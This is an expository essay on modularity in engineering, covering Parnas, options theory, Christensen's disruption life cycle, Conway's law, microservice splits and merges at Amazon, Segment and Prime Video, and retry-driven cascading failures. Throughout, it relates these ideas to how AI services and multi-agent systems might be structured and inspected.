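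### Hiding the decisions that may change

Engineers also have to choose where to divide a product. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small indexing program. The program reads lines of text, makes new versions of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. The conventional design had a module for each step, such as input or alphabetizing, so nearly every module depended on how the lines were laid out in memory. In Parnas's alternative, only one module depended on that layout, and the others called it to get, say, the third character of a word.

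Both designs work, and the finished programs could even be identical, but the designs differ in how much work it takes to change them. If the text becomes too long for main memory, a programmer has to change every module in the conventional design but only one in Parnas's. His rule was to find the decisions that are likely to change and hide each one inside a module. This takes foresight, and Parnas found a mistake in his own design. He had specified the order in which one module would supply the lines, which needlessly ruled out a version that produced them already sorted.

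Parnas warned that constant calls between modules could make a program slow. He proposed a tool that would let programmers write separate modules and would then merge them into one integrated program. Training a neural network produces the integrated version directly, without a modular version that developers can read or edit.

### Modules as options

In *Design Rules* (2000), Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark explained the value of modules with the theory of financial options. An option gives its owner the right to take a good result and ignore a bad one. A company that can replace its modules one at a time has an option on each of them.

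Suppose a product has four parts, and a new design for any part is equally likely to be worth 10 more or 10 less than the current one. If the product is integrated, the company has to accept all four new designs or none. The four together are an improvement in only 5 of 16 cases, and the average gain is 7.5. If the product is modular, the company keeps only the designs that worked, so each part gains 5 on average and the product gains 20. With two attempts at each design, the average gain rises to about 13 for the integrated product and 30 for the modular one.

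If the results of design attempts follow a normal distribution, dividing a product into modules multiplies the gain from the same number of attempts by the square root of the number of modules, so 25 modules give five times the gain. Baldwin and Clark also let designers run more experiments on the modules where experiments add the most value. In a thought experiment based on System/360, the computer family that IBM introduced in the 1960s, they found that a modular system could be worth 25 times as much as an integrated one. The estimate assumes that the modules don't interfere with one another and that somebody knows how widely results vary, which is very hard to measure for designs that nobody trades. But other companies did take advantage of the connections that IBM had standardized between System/360's components, and began attaching their own devices without its permission. By 1980 more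 than 200 new firms had entered the computer industry, and 80 percent of them made modules.

An integrated product is hard to improve by trial because each test measures only the combined effect of all the changes. This problem mostly doesn't arise inside a neural network. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how each weight contributed to the error, so the developer can adjust billions of weights at once and in different directions. Outside the network, the advantage of separate parts remains, since a company can try five search tools with the same model and keep the best without retraining anything.

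### Christensen's life cycle

Modularity limits a product's performance because a standard interface fixes choices that engineers could otherwise adjust to improve it. Clayton Christensen, the business scholar known for the theory of disruptive innovation, thought this limit matters only for part of a product's life. In *Disruption, disintegration and the dissipation of differentiability*, Christensen, Verlinden and Westerman (2002) conclude that integrated firms have the greatest advantage when customers need more performance than any product offers. Integration tends to be a disadvantage when products offer more performance than customers can use. Customers then care more about speed of delivery, customization or price, and firms that make one component well can usually serve them better.

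IBM's early mainframes are an example of the integrated phase. According to *OSBC2004* (2004), an account of a talk by Christensen, IBM's engineers, manufacturing staff and programmers had to work together several times a day. Apple's integrated computers later lost ground to the modular IBM PC. But IBM had bought the PC's operating system from Microsoft and its processor from Intel, and according to *Skate to Where the Money Will Be*, by Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden, those two companies took the largest share of the industry's profits. On Christensen's account, profits in a modular industry go to the makers of whichever components are still not good enough.

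### Disk drives and bicycles

The disk drive industry went through both phases. Christensen's *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* describes how large integrated firms at first developed new components for their leading customers. New companies sold drives with different architectures to customers the leaders ignored, then improved the drives until they could take the established markets too. Most of the integrated pioneers left the industry, and networks of smaller, more focused companies replaced them.

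In 1990, IBM shipped a disk drive with a magnetoresistive head, which can read a much stronger signal than an older head of the same size, according to the Computer History Museum's *1990*. Fujitsu, Hitachi and Hewlett-Packard didn't develop their own until 1994. The new heads had to be matched closely to the disk surface and the electronics, which put companies that bought standard components at a disadvantage. The management scholar Henry Chesbrough calls this a "modularity trap". In *Towards a Dynamics of Modularity* (2005), he describes disk-drive companies that struggled to adapt when their organization no longer suited their technology. IBM's four-year lead fits this explanation, but IBM also had a very large research laboratory, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much integration contributed.

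Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark had described a related problem in *Architectural Innovation* (1990), a study of the machines that align patterns on computer chips. They argued that a firm's knowledge of how parts fit together becomes part of its routines, such as which engineers talk to each other and what they leave out. The firm can then miss a change in how the parts connect when the parts themselves look familiar. When Canon introduced a new type of aligner, engineers at Kasper Instruments, a leading maker, examined it and decided it was a copy of their own, although Canon had changed how the parts worked together. *The Other Disruption* (2017) describes the same problem among phone makers after the iPhone, when only newer entrants such as Samsung could reorganize around the new design fast enough to challenge Apple.

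Bicycle gears went from modular to integrated. Riders used to combine levers, chains and sprockets from different makers and find each gear by feel. In the 1980s the Japanese company Shimano began selling levers that clicked for each gear but worked properly only with matching parts. Fixson and Park, in *The Power of Integrality*, found that making the product less modular turned a competitive industry into a near-monopoly. MacDuffie (2013) found that such reversals are normal. Companies that outsource a component often discover unexpected connections between it and the rest of the product, and bring some of the work back.

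Christensen's theory can explain Shimano's success on the assumption that shifting had never been good enough. But nobody seems to have known this before Shimano improved it, and a theory that identifies unmet needs only afterwards is hard to refute. Every's *Disrupting Disruption Pt. 2*, an essay about the technology analyst Ben Thompson, raises the possibility that products never become good enough for many customers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* consulted experts on 77 of Christensen's cases and found that only seven matched all four of the elements it tested. One element was that products had come to exceed customers' needs. The study tested disruption in general rather than integration specifically, but both theories depend on recognizing when customers have enough. The mechanism seems sound to imitators and pioneers alike, but its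 timing is much harder to predict.

### Pipelines and trained systems

In Christensen's life cycle, the integrated product comes first. Rohin Shah forecast the opposite order for AI, with a single trained system eventually overtaking separate services. In his summary of Drexler's report, he noted that structured systems tend to be available sooner and to need less computing.

Machine translation followed Shah's order. Google's older system was a pipeline of separately built components, such as one that matched phrases in the two languages and another that judged whether the result sounded fluent. In 2016 Google began replacing it with a neural network trained on pairs of sentences. Yonghui Wu and colleagues reported in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) that human judges found about 60 percent fewer errors in the network's translations of a set of simple sentences than in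 the older system's. Developers had tuned each component of the pipeline partly for its own goal, whereas training adjusted the whole network to produce a better translation.

Adjusting everything together did improve performance, so Christensen's mechanism worked. The order changed because this was impractical until developers had enough data and computing, and before that they had to supply the structure themselves. The new system still had some designed structure. It had separate parts for reading and writing sentences, and another program divided rare words into pieces beforehand. This gives some support to Hanson's reply in *How Lumpy AI Services?* that even the best learning systems have a lot of structure.

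Tools, by contrast, have become more modular. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI systems to outside software and data. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, and by that December more than 10,000 public servers offered tools through it. A developer could not sensibly train a company's sales records into a general model, because the records are private and change every day. Parnas's rule explains this division well. Knowledge that is stable and useful to everyone can go into the model's weights, while anything that changes often or belongs to someone else is better kept behind an interface.

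### Is AI good enough for the modular phase?

A practical test of whether a model is good enough is whether customers will pay more for a better one. If they mostly choose by price, the cheaper model is good enough for them. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay from more than four years after Drexler's report, predicts that developers will start from a few general models, adapt them to each task and compress them as much as they can while keeping performance acceptable. A model for translation could be compressed a lot, but one doing a chief executive's job might benefit so much from general ability that compressing it would never be worthwhile.

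AI is probably already good enough for routine translation, though a mistranslated contract can still be expensive. AI was not yet good enough for programming in 2025, when Windsurf's customers wanted Claude even though other models were available. That year OpenAI also released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further for the company's own coding agent. Christensen's theory predicts this kind of integration. AI is even further from being good enough to run a business, since all 15 businesses in Andon Labs' latest trial lost money.

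One job can contain tasks at both stages. In Samway and colleagues' coding teams, cheap models were useful as planners but made the results worse when they wrote the code. A company might therefore buy planning from whoever sells it cheapest and insist on a particular model for writing the code.

Users also expect more as AI improves. A programmer who was satisfied with an AI that completed single lines may want one that writes whole programs once it exists. In competitive work such as trading or computer security, no fixed level of performance is enough, because opponents get better systems too. The modular phase could therefore come early for transcription but never for trading.

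Even modular products can share flaws if they are built from the same few base models. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* suggests that central control over the base models roughly offsets this risk. That seems optimistic, because the developer can fix a shared flaw only after someone has found it.

### Interfaces that buyers don't reward

Christensen's theory predicts which products sell, but those may not be the safest. According to Shah's summary, clear channels between services improve safety because people can work out what a service could know from the information it receives and can monitor which other services it uses. Such channels may still be less competitive than learned ones because, as Ngo argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, people aren't smart enough to know how the best systems should represent information.

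Two AI services designing a chemical process together could exchange messages in English, which an inspector can read, or in numbers taken directly from their networks, which might preserve more information and cost less. A buyer who sees only the finished design has little reason to pay extra for English, and much of the harm from a dangerous design may fall on people who live near the plant rather than the buyer. A bank that has to explain its decisions to an auditor would have a reason to pay for readable messages, so demand for them will vary with who bears the consequences.

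Even a commercially successful interface may be of little use to an inspector. Parnas wanted interfaces to reveal as little as possible about a module's inner workings, so that programmers could change those workings without disrupting anyone else's work. This makes a service easy to replace, but an inspector may need the hidden information.

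## Do systems take the shape of the organizations that build them?

A product's interfaces may depend on who built it as well as on what buyers want. In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), the computer scientist Melvin Conway argued that any organization that designs a system will produce a design whose structure copies the organization's communication structure. By Conway's account, the Harvard Business Review had rejected the paper because he hadn't proved his thesis. Fred Brooks later called the idea "Conway's Law" in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his classic book on programming, and the name is still used.

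### Conway's argument

If two parts of a finished system exchange something, the people who designed them must have agreed on what passes between them and in what form. Designers of unconnected parts had no such agreement to make. A diagram of the parts and their connections therefore has the same shape as a diagram of the design groups and their lines of communication, except that one group may have designed several parts.

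This only shows that a finished system and its organization match. Conway also thought the organization comes first. Several designs could usually do a job, but managers have to assign people to groups before anyone knows which design is best. If two groups have no way to communicate, they can't pursue any design that requires them to work closely together.

In Conway's best-known example, a research company had eight people to write two compilers, programs that translate a programming language into instructions for a computer. Five people wrote the COBOL compiler, which ended up running in five phases, and three wrote the ALGOL compiler, which ran in three. But the company had assigned people after estimating the difficulty of each job, so the COBOL compiler may have needed more phases anyway.

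Conway conceded in a note that his claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation. A standard lets two parts work together without direct communication between their designers. For example, developers who connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol only have to follow a published document, and most never talk to one another.

### Dependency matrices

Management researchers study a broader claim, called the mirroring hypothesis, that the technical dependencies between a system's parts match the organizational ties between the people who build them. One part depends on another if a change to the second may force a change to the first. Ties include regular communication, a shared office and a shared employer. Unlike Conway's law, the hypothesis doesn't specify whether the organization shapes the system or the system shapes the organization.

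Suppose the software for an online shop has four parts. Search and checkout both use the catalog, and receipts use the checkout. A dependency matrix lists the parts along both sides, and each row shows what one part depends on:

| | Catalog | Search | Checkout | Receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalog | itself | | | |
| Search | direct | itself | | |
| Checkout | direct | | itself | |
| Receipts | indirect | | direct | itself |

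To test for mirroring, a researcher makes a second matrix of the ties between the designers and compares it with the matrix of direct dependencies. Suppose Ann designed the catalog, Ben the search, Cara the checkout and Dev the receipts. Mirroring predicts that Ann talks to Ben and Cara, that Cara talks to Dev, and that the other three pairs don't talk. If only Ann and Cara depart from this prediction, by never talking, the matrices match for five of the six pairs. The researcher can expect trouble where they don't match, since Ann might stop including tax in the listed prices without telling Cara, and the checkout would then charge the wrong amount.

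The share of filled cells, which researchers call the propagation cost, measures how far changes can spread. Here 8 of 16 cells are filled, so a change to a randomly chosen part could affect half the parts on average, counting the part itself. If the checkout kept its own price list, neither it nor the receipts would depend on the catalog, and the propagation cost would fall to 6/16, or 37.5 percent.

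### Matched pairs of programs

In *Exploring the Duality Between Product and Organizational Architectures*, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) used this measure to compare programs that do the same job but come from different kinds of organization. They counted one file as dependent on another if it called a function in that file, directly or through other files. Large, scattered groups of contributors, many of them volunteers, wrote the open-source programs, while smaller teams, mostly working together inside one company, wrote the others.

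| Type of program | Propagation cost, loosely organized project | Propagation cost, close-knit team |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | 7.7% | 47.1% |
| Word processor | 8.3% | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | 23.6% | 54.3% |
| Operating system (Linux and Solaris) | 7.2% | 22.6% |
| Operating system (Linux and XNU) | 7.2% | 24.8% |
| Database | 11.3% | 43.2% |

The close-knit team's program had the higher propagation cost every time, by a factor of 2.3 to 6.1. These programs didn't always have more direct dependencies, but their dependencies tended to form longer chains.

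Gnumeric, the open-source spreadsheet, was much less modular than the other open-source programs. Its developers were also more tightly organized. One developer had made almost 40 percent of the changes and the top four had made about 70 percent, while the top four contributors to the Apache web server had made less than 25 percent. This fits the hypothesis, but the researchers looked for an explanation only after noticing the anomaly, and spreadsheets may simply need a tighter design.

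The comparison can't show that the organization caused the design. In a close-knit team, a programmer can ask a colleague how another part works and use the answer to make the program faster, which adds a dependency. Volunteers who never meet have fewer chances to do this. But volunteers also choose what to work on, and they may avoid programs they can't understand piece by piece. Since MacCormack and colleagues included only large, successful open-source projects, the modular designs may have attracted the volunteers.

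### A review of 142 studies

*The Mirroring Hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies of software, cars, aircraft and other products. Fifty of them tested whether a product's technical dependencies mirrored the organizational ties within or between firms. Of these, 70 percent found clear mirroring, 22 percent found partial mirroring and 8 percent found none. But among 18 studies of open collaborative projects, most of which write software, 10 found no mirroring.

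This can be consistent with the matched pairs, because MacCormack and colleagues compared whole projects, while many of the studies in the review looked inside a project. Within a project, contributors often work on several modules, and people in different countries may change the same module on the same day. They can do this without much discussion because everyone can see the current code, try a change and undo it if it fails. Biologists call this kind of coordination through a shared object stigmergy, and ants do it by leaving trails. It works only if nobody needs to know what the others are about to do.

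Another 64 studies examined how well firms performed. Mirroring usually worked, but ten of them described firms that had divided the work into modules before understanding how the parts affected one another. Chrysler, for example, gave a supplier written specifications for the Jeep Cherokee's windshield wipers. The supplier misunderstood some of them, the design failed, and the two companies started again with daily phone calls and regular meetings.

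In 20 of the studies, firms kept some knowledge of parts they didn't make themselves, and all of these firms did well. The success rate among all firms that do this is probably lower, because, as Colfer and Baldwin note, management researchers tend to study successful companies.

### Organization and failures in Windows Vista

If parts fail because their designers don't coordinate, an organization chart should help predict which parts will fail. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, tested this on Windows Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code and several thousand engineers. For each program file, they calculated eight organizational measures, including how many engineers had edited its code, how many of those had left Microsoft, and the level in the hierarchy of the lowest manager whose staff had made more than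 three quarters of the edits.

About 86 percent of the files that these measures identified as prone to failure really were, and the measures identified 84 percent of all such files. For code churn, a measure of how much the code had changed, the figures were 79 and 80 percent. Measures of the code's complexity identified only 66 percent of the failure-prone files.

This is strong evidence that organizational data can predict failures, but weaker evidence about what causes them. One of the eight measures counts edits, which is close to code churn, and difficult code may attract more engineers because it keeps breaking. Nagappan and colleagues also didn't test whether Vista's structure matched Microsoft's.

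### Which shapes which?

Conway thought that organizations shape designs, but the sociologist James Thompson argued in 1967 that technology should shape organizations, with people put in the same group if their tasks depend on each other. Whole industries have also changed to match their products. In all seven industry studies that Colfer and Baldwin classed as descriptive, the product became more modular and the industry then broke up into more specialized firms.

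Firms can also use Conway's law deliberately. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, describes the "Inverse Conway Maneuver", in which a company arranges its teams to match the software it wants. For example, a company that wants the checkout to be independent of the catalog would give each its own team and have them communicate through a fixed interface. Managers must first know where the boundaries should go, and Chrysler's experience shows how a boundary can fail when the two sides don't understand each other.

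Other firms have changed the design without reorganizing first. When outside developers found the Mozilla web browser's code too complex to work on, a team at Netscape rewrote it to be more modular while keeping the same functions. Sony's engineers designed the Walkman as a set of parts they could recombine into many models. According to Colfer and Baldwin, these teams were working against the influence of their own organizations, because people who sit together and share an employer tend to let modules become dependent on one another. Conway's law therefore seems to describe a strong tendency that managers can resist if they make modularity a priority.

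### One laboratory or many suppliers

Conway's argument doesn't apply inside a single broad model trained by one laboratory, because training sets the network's connections and employees don't negotiate interfaces between, say, grammar and chemistry. The laboratory's organization could still affect the parts that people write separately, such as tools, filters and standing instructions. *Arbiter* (2026), a paper on finding contradictions in such instructions, reports that two sections of the instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, conflicted, as if separate teams had added them. But the paper infers the teams from the text, so the example illustrates Conway's law without testing it.

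The matched pairs suggest that even the handwritten parts will become closely connected if a single team can change all of them. A laboratory's organization therefore does little to support the inspectable boundaries that CAIS needs, so its managers would have to insist on them, as Netscape's did.

When many firms supply a system's parts, the boundaries between those parts should be clearer, because the firms share less information. *Beyond the "Mirroring" Hypothesis*, a study of 100 components and supply relationships in the air conditioning industry, found that buyers and suppliers shared less information about loosely connected components, as long as the component's design was stable. AI services often lack this stability. A company might buy a summarizing service and a fact-checking service, then find after the summarizer is updated that the checker works badly on the new style of summary.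 Anyone who combines such services needs to know more about them than their interfaces show.

Separate suppliers can also share a hidden dependency. Suppose four services never call one another. Each depends only on itself, so the propagation cost is 4/16, or 25 percent. If all four run on the same base model, the matrix should include that model as a fifth part. Then 9 of its 25 cells are filled, and the propagation cost is only 36 percent, but a change to the base model can affect all four services. A matrix that records only the calls between services would miss this shared dependency, no matter how many companies supply the services.

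### AI agents with job titles

Some multi-agent systems copy a human organization. MetaGPT, for instance, gives its agents titles such as architect, engineer and tester. No published study seems to measure whether the software such teams produce mirrors their roles. The nearest work mostly proposes ways to study this. *The Specification Gap* (2026) treats the agents as the organization in Conway's law and their shared specification as its communication, and describes an experiment that varies how complete the specification is. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) suggests testing whether delegation between agents and the context they share help explain which parts of a program change together, after controlling for communication between people.

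Many job titles wouldn't produce a clear prediction anyway. An architect and a tester do different stages of the work, but mirroring predicts something only if each agent builds a different part of the program, such as the catalog or the checkout. Researchers could have a single agent and several teams divided this way build the same program, then compare the propagation costs. In Samway and colleagues' coding teams, adding programmers split the code into more files, which hints at what researchers might find.

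In *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study at the Brazilian bank Itaú, the planned modules determined the division of labor, as Thompson would have expected. One engineer worked with several agents, and gave the core modules, such as business rules, to a coding agent under close supervision. Another agent worked on routine modules with much more autonomy.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, argue that job titles and strict modules impose the limits of human memory on systems that don't have those limits. When a developer agent hands code to a tester agent, it must reduce what it knows to a few paragraphs of English. They would prefer agents to coordinate through the code itself, much as open-source contributors do. They accept that roles help people interpret the work and assign responsibility for it, but they offer no experiment showing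 that agents would do better without roles. Modules also limit how far a mistake can spread, which matters however much the programmer can remember.

Conway recommended keeping organizations flexible, because the first design is almost never the best. This is hard for human organizations, partly because abandoning a plan is expensive and embarrassing. *Loosely-Structured Software* (2026) describes how AI agents can form temporary teams while they work. If an orchestrator detects that the catalog and the checkout are closely connected, it can give both to one agent within hours.

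## Why do software teams split programs into services and merge them again?

Human programmers also redraw the boundaries inside their programs, though it can take them months or years. They can build a program as a monolith, which they install and start as one unit, or as microservices, which are small programs that they deploy separately and connect over a network. A monolith can still consist of modules. Programmers have to decide whether each module should also run as a separate program, and several well-known companies have changed their minds about this.

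### From function call to network request

In an online shop built as a monolith, the checkout gets a price by calling a function in the catalog, which takes a few billionths of a second. If the catalog is a microservice, the checkout has to encode its request as bytes and send it over the network. The catalog decodes the request, looks up the price and sends back an encoded reply. The exchange often takes about half a millisecond within one data center, roughly 100,000 times as long as the function call. Users don't notice one delay of this length, but a page that makes hundreds of requests in a row becomes slow.

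The checkout can now keep running when the catalog fails, but this takes extra programming. If no reply arrives, the checkout can't detect whether its request was lost, the catalog crashed, or the reply was lost. It can safely request a price again. But repeating a request to charge a card may charge the customer twice, so programmers have to number the payments and make the payment service ignore duplicates.

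Small failure rates also add up. Netflix's engineers calculated in *Fault Tolerance in a High Volume, Distributed System* (2012) that if a program depends on 30 services, each available 99.99 percent of the time, all 30 are available at once only 99.7 percent of the time (0.9999³⁰). The program would then be disrupted for more than two hours a month, unless it can run without a service that is down.

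Splitting a program into services can make its data harder to keep consistent. A monolith with one database can record an order and reduce the stock in a single transaction, so the database makes both changes or neither. If orders and stock have separate databases, one change can succeed while the other fails. Programmers have to write code that cancels the order or refunds the customer when this happens, and the two databases don't match until that code runs.

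Programmers release all the parts of a monolith together, so the parts always have matching versions. With microservices, a new version of the checkout service may have to work with an old version of the catalog service. *Towards Modern Development of Cloud Applications* (Ghemawat, Grandl and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of more than 100 catastrophic failures in eight widely used systems. Two thirds of the failures came from interactions between different versions. The study looked at failures during upgrades, so such interactions presumably cause a smaller share of all failures.

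In return for this trouble, the catalog team can release a change without waiting for the checkout team. It can also choose its own programming language, and everyone knows whom to call when the catalog breaks.

### Why Amazon and Netflix split their programs

Amazon's website began as a monolith called Obidos. *From monolithic to distributed architectures* (2019) quotes Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, as saying that in 1998 every development team worked on the same application and had to coordinate each release with all the others. In ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Werner Vogels* (2006), Vogels said that by 2001 the program could no longer grow. Parts that needed more capacity shared resources with unrelated code, so Amazon couldn't expand them separately, and no part had a clear owner.

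Amazon gave each service its own data, which other services could reach only through an interface. Each service also had its own team, which followed the rule "You build it, you run it." By 2006, a visit to the home page called more than 100 services. Vogels named testing as a major difficulty, because Amazon could hardly build a copy of itself for tests, with the same machines and customers.

Netflix began moving to Amazon's cloud after a database failure in August 2008 kept it from shipping DVDs for three days. Netflix reported in *Completing the Netflix Cloud Migration* (2016) that the move took seven years and that it replaced its monolith with hundreds of microservices along the way. SmartData Collective quotes two Netflix engineers as saying that each service got its own release schedule, often weekly, and that the company broke up its central deployment team.

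Netflix also reported fewer interruptions, but it changed its data centers, its databases and the structure of its program during the same period, so this is weak evidence for microservices in particular. Its viewing had grown about a thousandfold in eight years, and few companies have to plan for such growth.

### Segment's return to a monolith

Segment, now part of Twilio, collects data about what people do in its customers' apps and forwards it to more than 100 other products, such as Google Analytics. According to Twilio's *Goodbye Microservices* (2018), a single queue originally held the data for all these destinations. When one destination went down, failed deliveries filled the queue and delayed the rest, so Segment gave each destination its own queue and service. It later gave each one its own code repository, so that a failing test for one destination no longer blocked work on the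 others.

The services shared some libraries, including code that finds a user's name however an app has labeled it. Changing a library meant testing and releasing dozens of services, so engineers in a hurry updated only the service they were working on, and eventually all the services used different versions. Some services handled a few events a day and others thousands a second. When a low-traffic service suddenly became busy, engineers lost sleep adding capacity by hand. Three full-time engineers spent most of their time keeping the system running.

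Segment then merged more than 140 services into one, with a single version of each library. A large shared pool of workers could absorb a sudden load on any destination. The team had made 32 improvements to the shared libraries under the old design, and a year later it counted 46 under the new one. But a bug in the code for one destination could now crash the service for all of them.

When it merged the services, Segment also built a new system to replace the queues and changed its tests to replay recorded responses instead of contacting the destinations. The change to the tests cut a full run from as much as an hour to milliseconds, and Segment could have made it without merging anything. Segment kept microservices in other parts of its infrastructure. Because one small team ran all 140 services, the split had never given separate teams more freedom, which was one of Amazon's main reasons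 for splitting.

### Prime Video's monitoring tool

Amazon's Prime Video has a tool that checks live streams for defects such as frozen pictures. One component splits the video into frames, and others look for defects. In the first version, a cloud service called AWS Step Functions coordinated the components. It charged for each step, and the tool took several steps for every second of video. The components passed frames to one another by uploading them to storage and downloading them again, which also cost money. The tool hit a hard limit at about 5 percent of the expected load.

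*Scaling up the Prime Video audio/video monitoring service and reducing costs by 90%* (2023) describes how Prime Video's engineers then moved all the components into one process. The frames stayed in memory, and infrastructure costs fell by more than 90 percent. As they added more defect detectors, the program outgrew a single server, so they ran several copies of it with different detectors in each. They also duplicated the expensive video conversion to keep it close to the detectors, because converting once and storing the result was not cost-effective.

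The 90 percent saving applies to this one tool, and Prime Video did not merge its whole service. Some of the saving probably came from dropping a service that charges for every step, and the engineers could have dropped it while keeping several microservices. Adrian Cockcroft, who had promoted microservices at Netflix, thought most commentators had overlooked that the team did what he had recommended for years, which was to build a first version quickly from ready-made cloud services and then optimize it.

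### Google's proposal to decide later

Ghemawat and colleagues at Google argue that programmers decide too early which parts of a program should run separately. When they split a program into microservices, they fix this at the same time as they divide the code. The researchers propose that programmers instead write one program made of components with clear interfaces. Supporting software, called a runtime, then places components together or on different machines, and can move them as the load changes. A call between components becomes a network request only if they are in different processes. During an update, each user's request stays within one version of the program, so old and new components never exchange messages.

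They tested a prototype on a demonstration shop with eleven microservices, at 10,000 requests a second. They first rewrote the whole shop in one programming language to make the comparison fair.

| Version of the shop | Processor cores | Median response time |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven microservices with standard tools | 78 | 5.47 ms |
| Eleven separate components on the prototype | 28 | 2.66 ms |
| All eleven components in one process | 9 | 0.38 ms |

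Merging the components saved 19 cores, but the prototype had already saved 50 while they were still separate. Most of those 50 came from a more compact message format, which can leave out data labels only because all the components run the same version. The demonstration shop also does very little work per request, so communication accounted for most of its processor use. A program that did more computing per request would save a smaller share of its cores.

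Google released the prototype as Service Weaver, but few programmers used it directly, because doing so meant rewriting large parts of their existing programs. The project went into maintenance mode in December 2024. Ghemawat and colleagues accept that a program too large for one team may need several separately released parts, which was Amazon's problem in 1998.

In *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform*, Fagbola (2026) compares two editions of a commercial banking platform, built from the same code but sold as either nine separate programs or three. Both editions gave the same results in 47 tests of financial operations. The merged edition handled 2.3 times as many read requests with less than half the memory, but its estimated computing bill was only 11 to 24 percent lower, because cloud providers charge for reserved capacity even when it goes unused.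 In the merged edition, one crash could also take down five modules at once. Fagbola ran the comparison on an emulation of Amazon's cloud, so a bank's actual savings could differ.

### How common are reversals?

Su, Li and Taibi (2024), in *From Microservice to Monolith*, say that teams are increasingly switching back from microservices to a monolith, but they found only four documented cases, including Segment and Prime Video. Companies are probably also more likely to write about merging services when it succeeds, so we can't tell from these cases how often it works.

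More research exists on splitting, but much of it is about how to do it. *Refactoring Towards Microservices* (2025) draws on 88 papers, few of which deal with practitioners' views, and on a 2023 survey with 66 responses. *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 study from Tampere University, reviews 51 sources and concludes that microservices were ineffective in several organizations that lacked the technical platform or team structure to support them. This fits Segment's experience, although the sources were not chosen systematically.

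*Balancing Microservices and Monolithic Architectures* (2026) cites an industrial survey of migrations to microservices by Di Francesco, Lago and Malavolta, which concluded that neither microservices nor a monolith is better in every case. The right choice depends on factors such as an organization's size and line of business.

There seems to be no good survey evidence yet on whether AI coding tools affect the choice, and they could encourage either splitting or merging. Segment's engineers considered automating library updates but never built the tools for it. A coding agent could now make the same change in 140 repositories, which removes one reason to merge. It could also do the rewriting that discouraged people from using Service Weaver, which would make merging easier.

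### The right size for an AI service

In *Monoliths are not dinosaurs* (2023), a post on the blog All Things Distributed, Vogels suggests that engineers consider merging services that always contribute to the same response, have the same performance and security needs, and belong to one team. He also reviews a program's structure whenever its load grows tenfold. Amazon's storage service, S3, launched in 2006 with eight microservices and had 262 by 2019, according to Tom Killalea's interview with Vogels. By 2023 it had more than 300.

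Companies can have similar reasons to split AI services. A company that sorts a million emails and reviews ten contracts a day has a reason to use separate services for the two jobs, because a cheap model can do the sorting. If tax rules change every year, a separate tax service lets the company update and retest only that part. Different suppliers will also change their services on different dates, whatever the buyer prefers.

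Several of the reasons for splitting software into services don't apply to copies of one model. Any idle copy can take any job, so the copies can share one pool of chips, much as Segment's destinations came to share one pool of workers. A developer can't release new weights for the translating copy alone, because that would make it a different model. Copies also don't need small teams of their own to feel responsible for their work. The people who write the copies' instructions and tools may still want separate teams and release dates, which they can have without changing the model.

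Separate copies of a model still limit some failures. If one crashes or fills its context with irrelevant material, the others can continue, although they share any flaw in the weights. Copies may also need access to different records, and merging can weaken the limits on what each can access. While testing the merged banking platform, Fagbola found that a module missing one setup step would have handled requests without restricting them to the right institution's data.

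Splitting work among AI agents also has different drawbacks. A large model may take several seconds to answer, so a few milliseconds on the network hardly matter. But writing and reading messages takes much more computing, and a summary can leave out something the receiving agent needs. Prime Video duplicated its video conversion instead of sharing the result. Two copies of an AI agent can similarly each read the original document, which takes more computing but means that neither depends on the other's summary.

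Merging AI models is also harder to undo than merging microservices. Prime Video kept the same components when it merged its microservices, and programmers could still find the boundaries between them in the code. It could divide the detectors again when they outgrew one server. When a developer trains one model to replace five specialized ones, the new model has no such boundaries. Inspectors can no longer read the messages that used to pass between the five models, and if the merger turns out badly, the developer can't easily recover the five models from the new one.

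## How can a system fail when every part works?

When a program is split into services, each service spends time waiting for others. If a reply is late, the waiting service usually sends the request again. This works well if the network lost a message, but if the other service is overloaded, the repeated request adds to its load. The whole system can stop doing useful work even if every service follows its instructions and interprets the others' messages correctly.

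A cascading failure spreads from part to part. Suppose four servers can each handle 100 requests a second and each receives 80. If one crashes, the other three have to share 320 requests, or about 107 each, so they may crash too. A retry storm is a flood of repeated requests from programs that got no answer in time. A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has passed.

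### How retries multiply

Suppose a shop's website calls an order service, which calls a stock service, which calls a database, and each of the three callers makes up to four attempts. If the database doesn't respond, the stock service tries four times and then reports a failure. The order service then calls the stock service again, which leads to four more attempts, and the website retries the order service in the same way. One click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to a database that was already failing to respond.

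Retries in a single layer can be enough to keep a service down. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally gets 700. Callers that get no response within a time limit retry up to three times. A backup job on the same machines then cuts the capacity to 600. The queue grows by 100 requests a second, and soon the wait is longer than the time limit. The server still processes each request that reaches the front of the queue, but by then the caller has given up and sent another. Once every attempt times out, each request is sent four times, and the load rises from 700 requests a second to 2,800.

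When the backup job ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but demand is still 2,800, so the service stays down. The backup job triggered the failure, but retries sustain it, because late answers cause retries and those retries make later answers late too.

The loop depends on both the retries and the work wasted on abandoned requests. If the server could skip abandoned requests, it would complete 1,000 useful ones a second while only 700 new ones arrived, and the backlog would clear. As long as every attempt fails, each request uses the capacity of four, so the load has to fall below 1,000/4 = 250 new requests a second before the server can catch up. After that, answers arrive on time again and operators can let the load return to 700.

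Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, prove a general version of this result:

safe load = normal capacity / (w<sub>L</sub> × w<sub>C</sub>)

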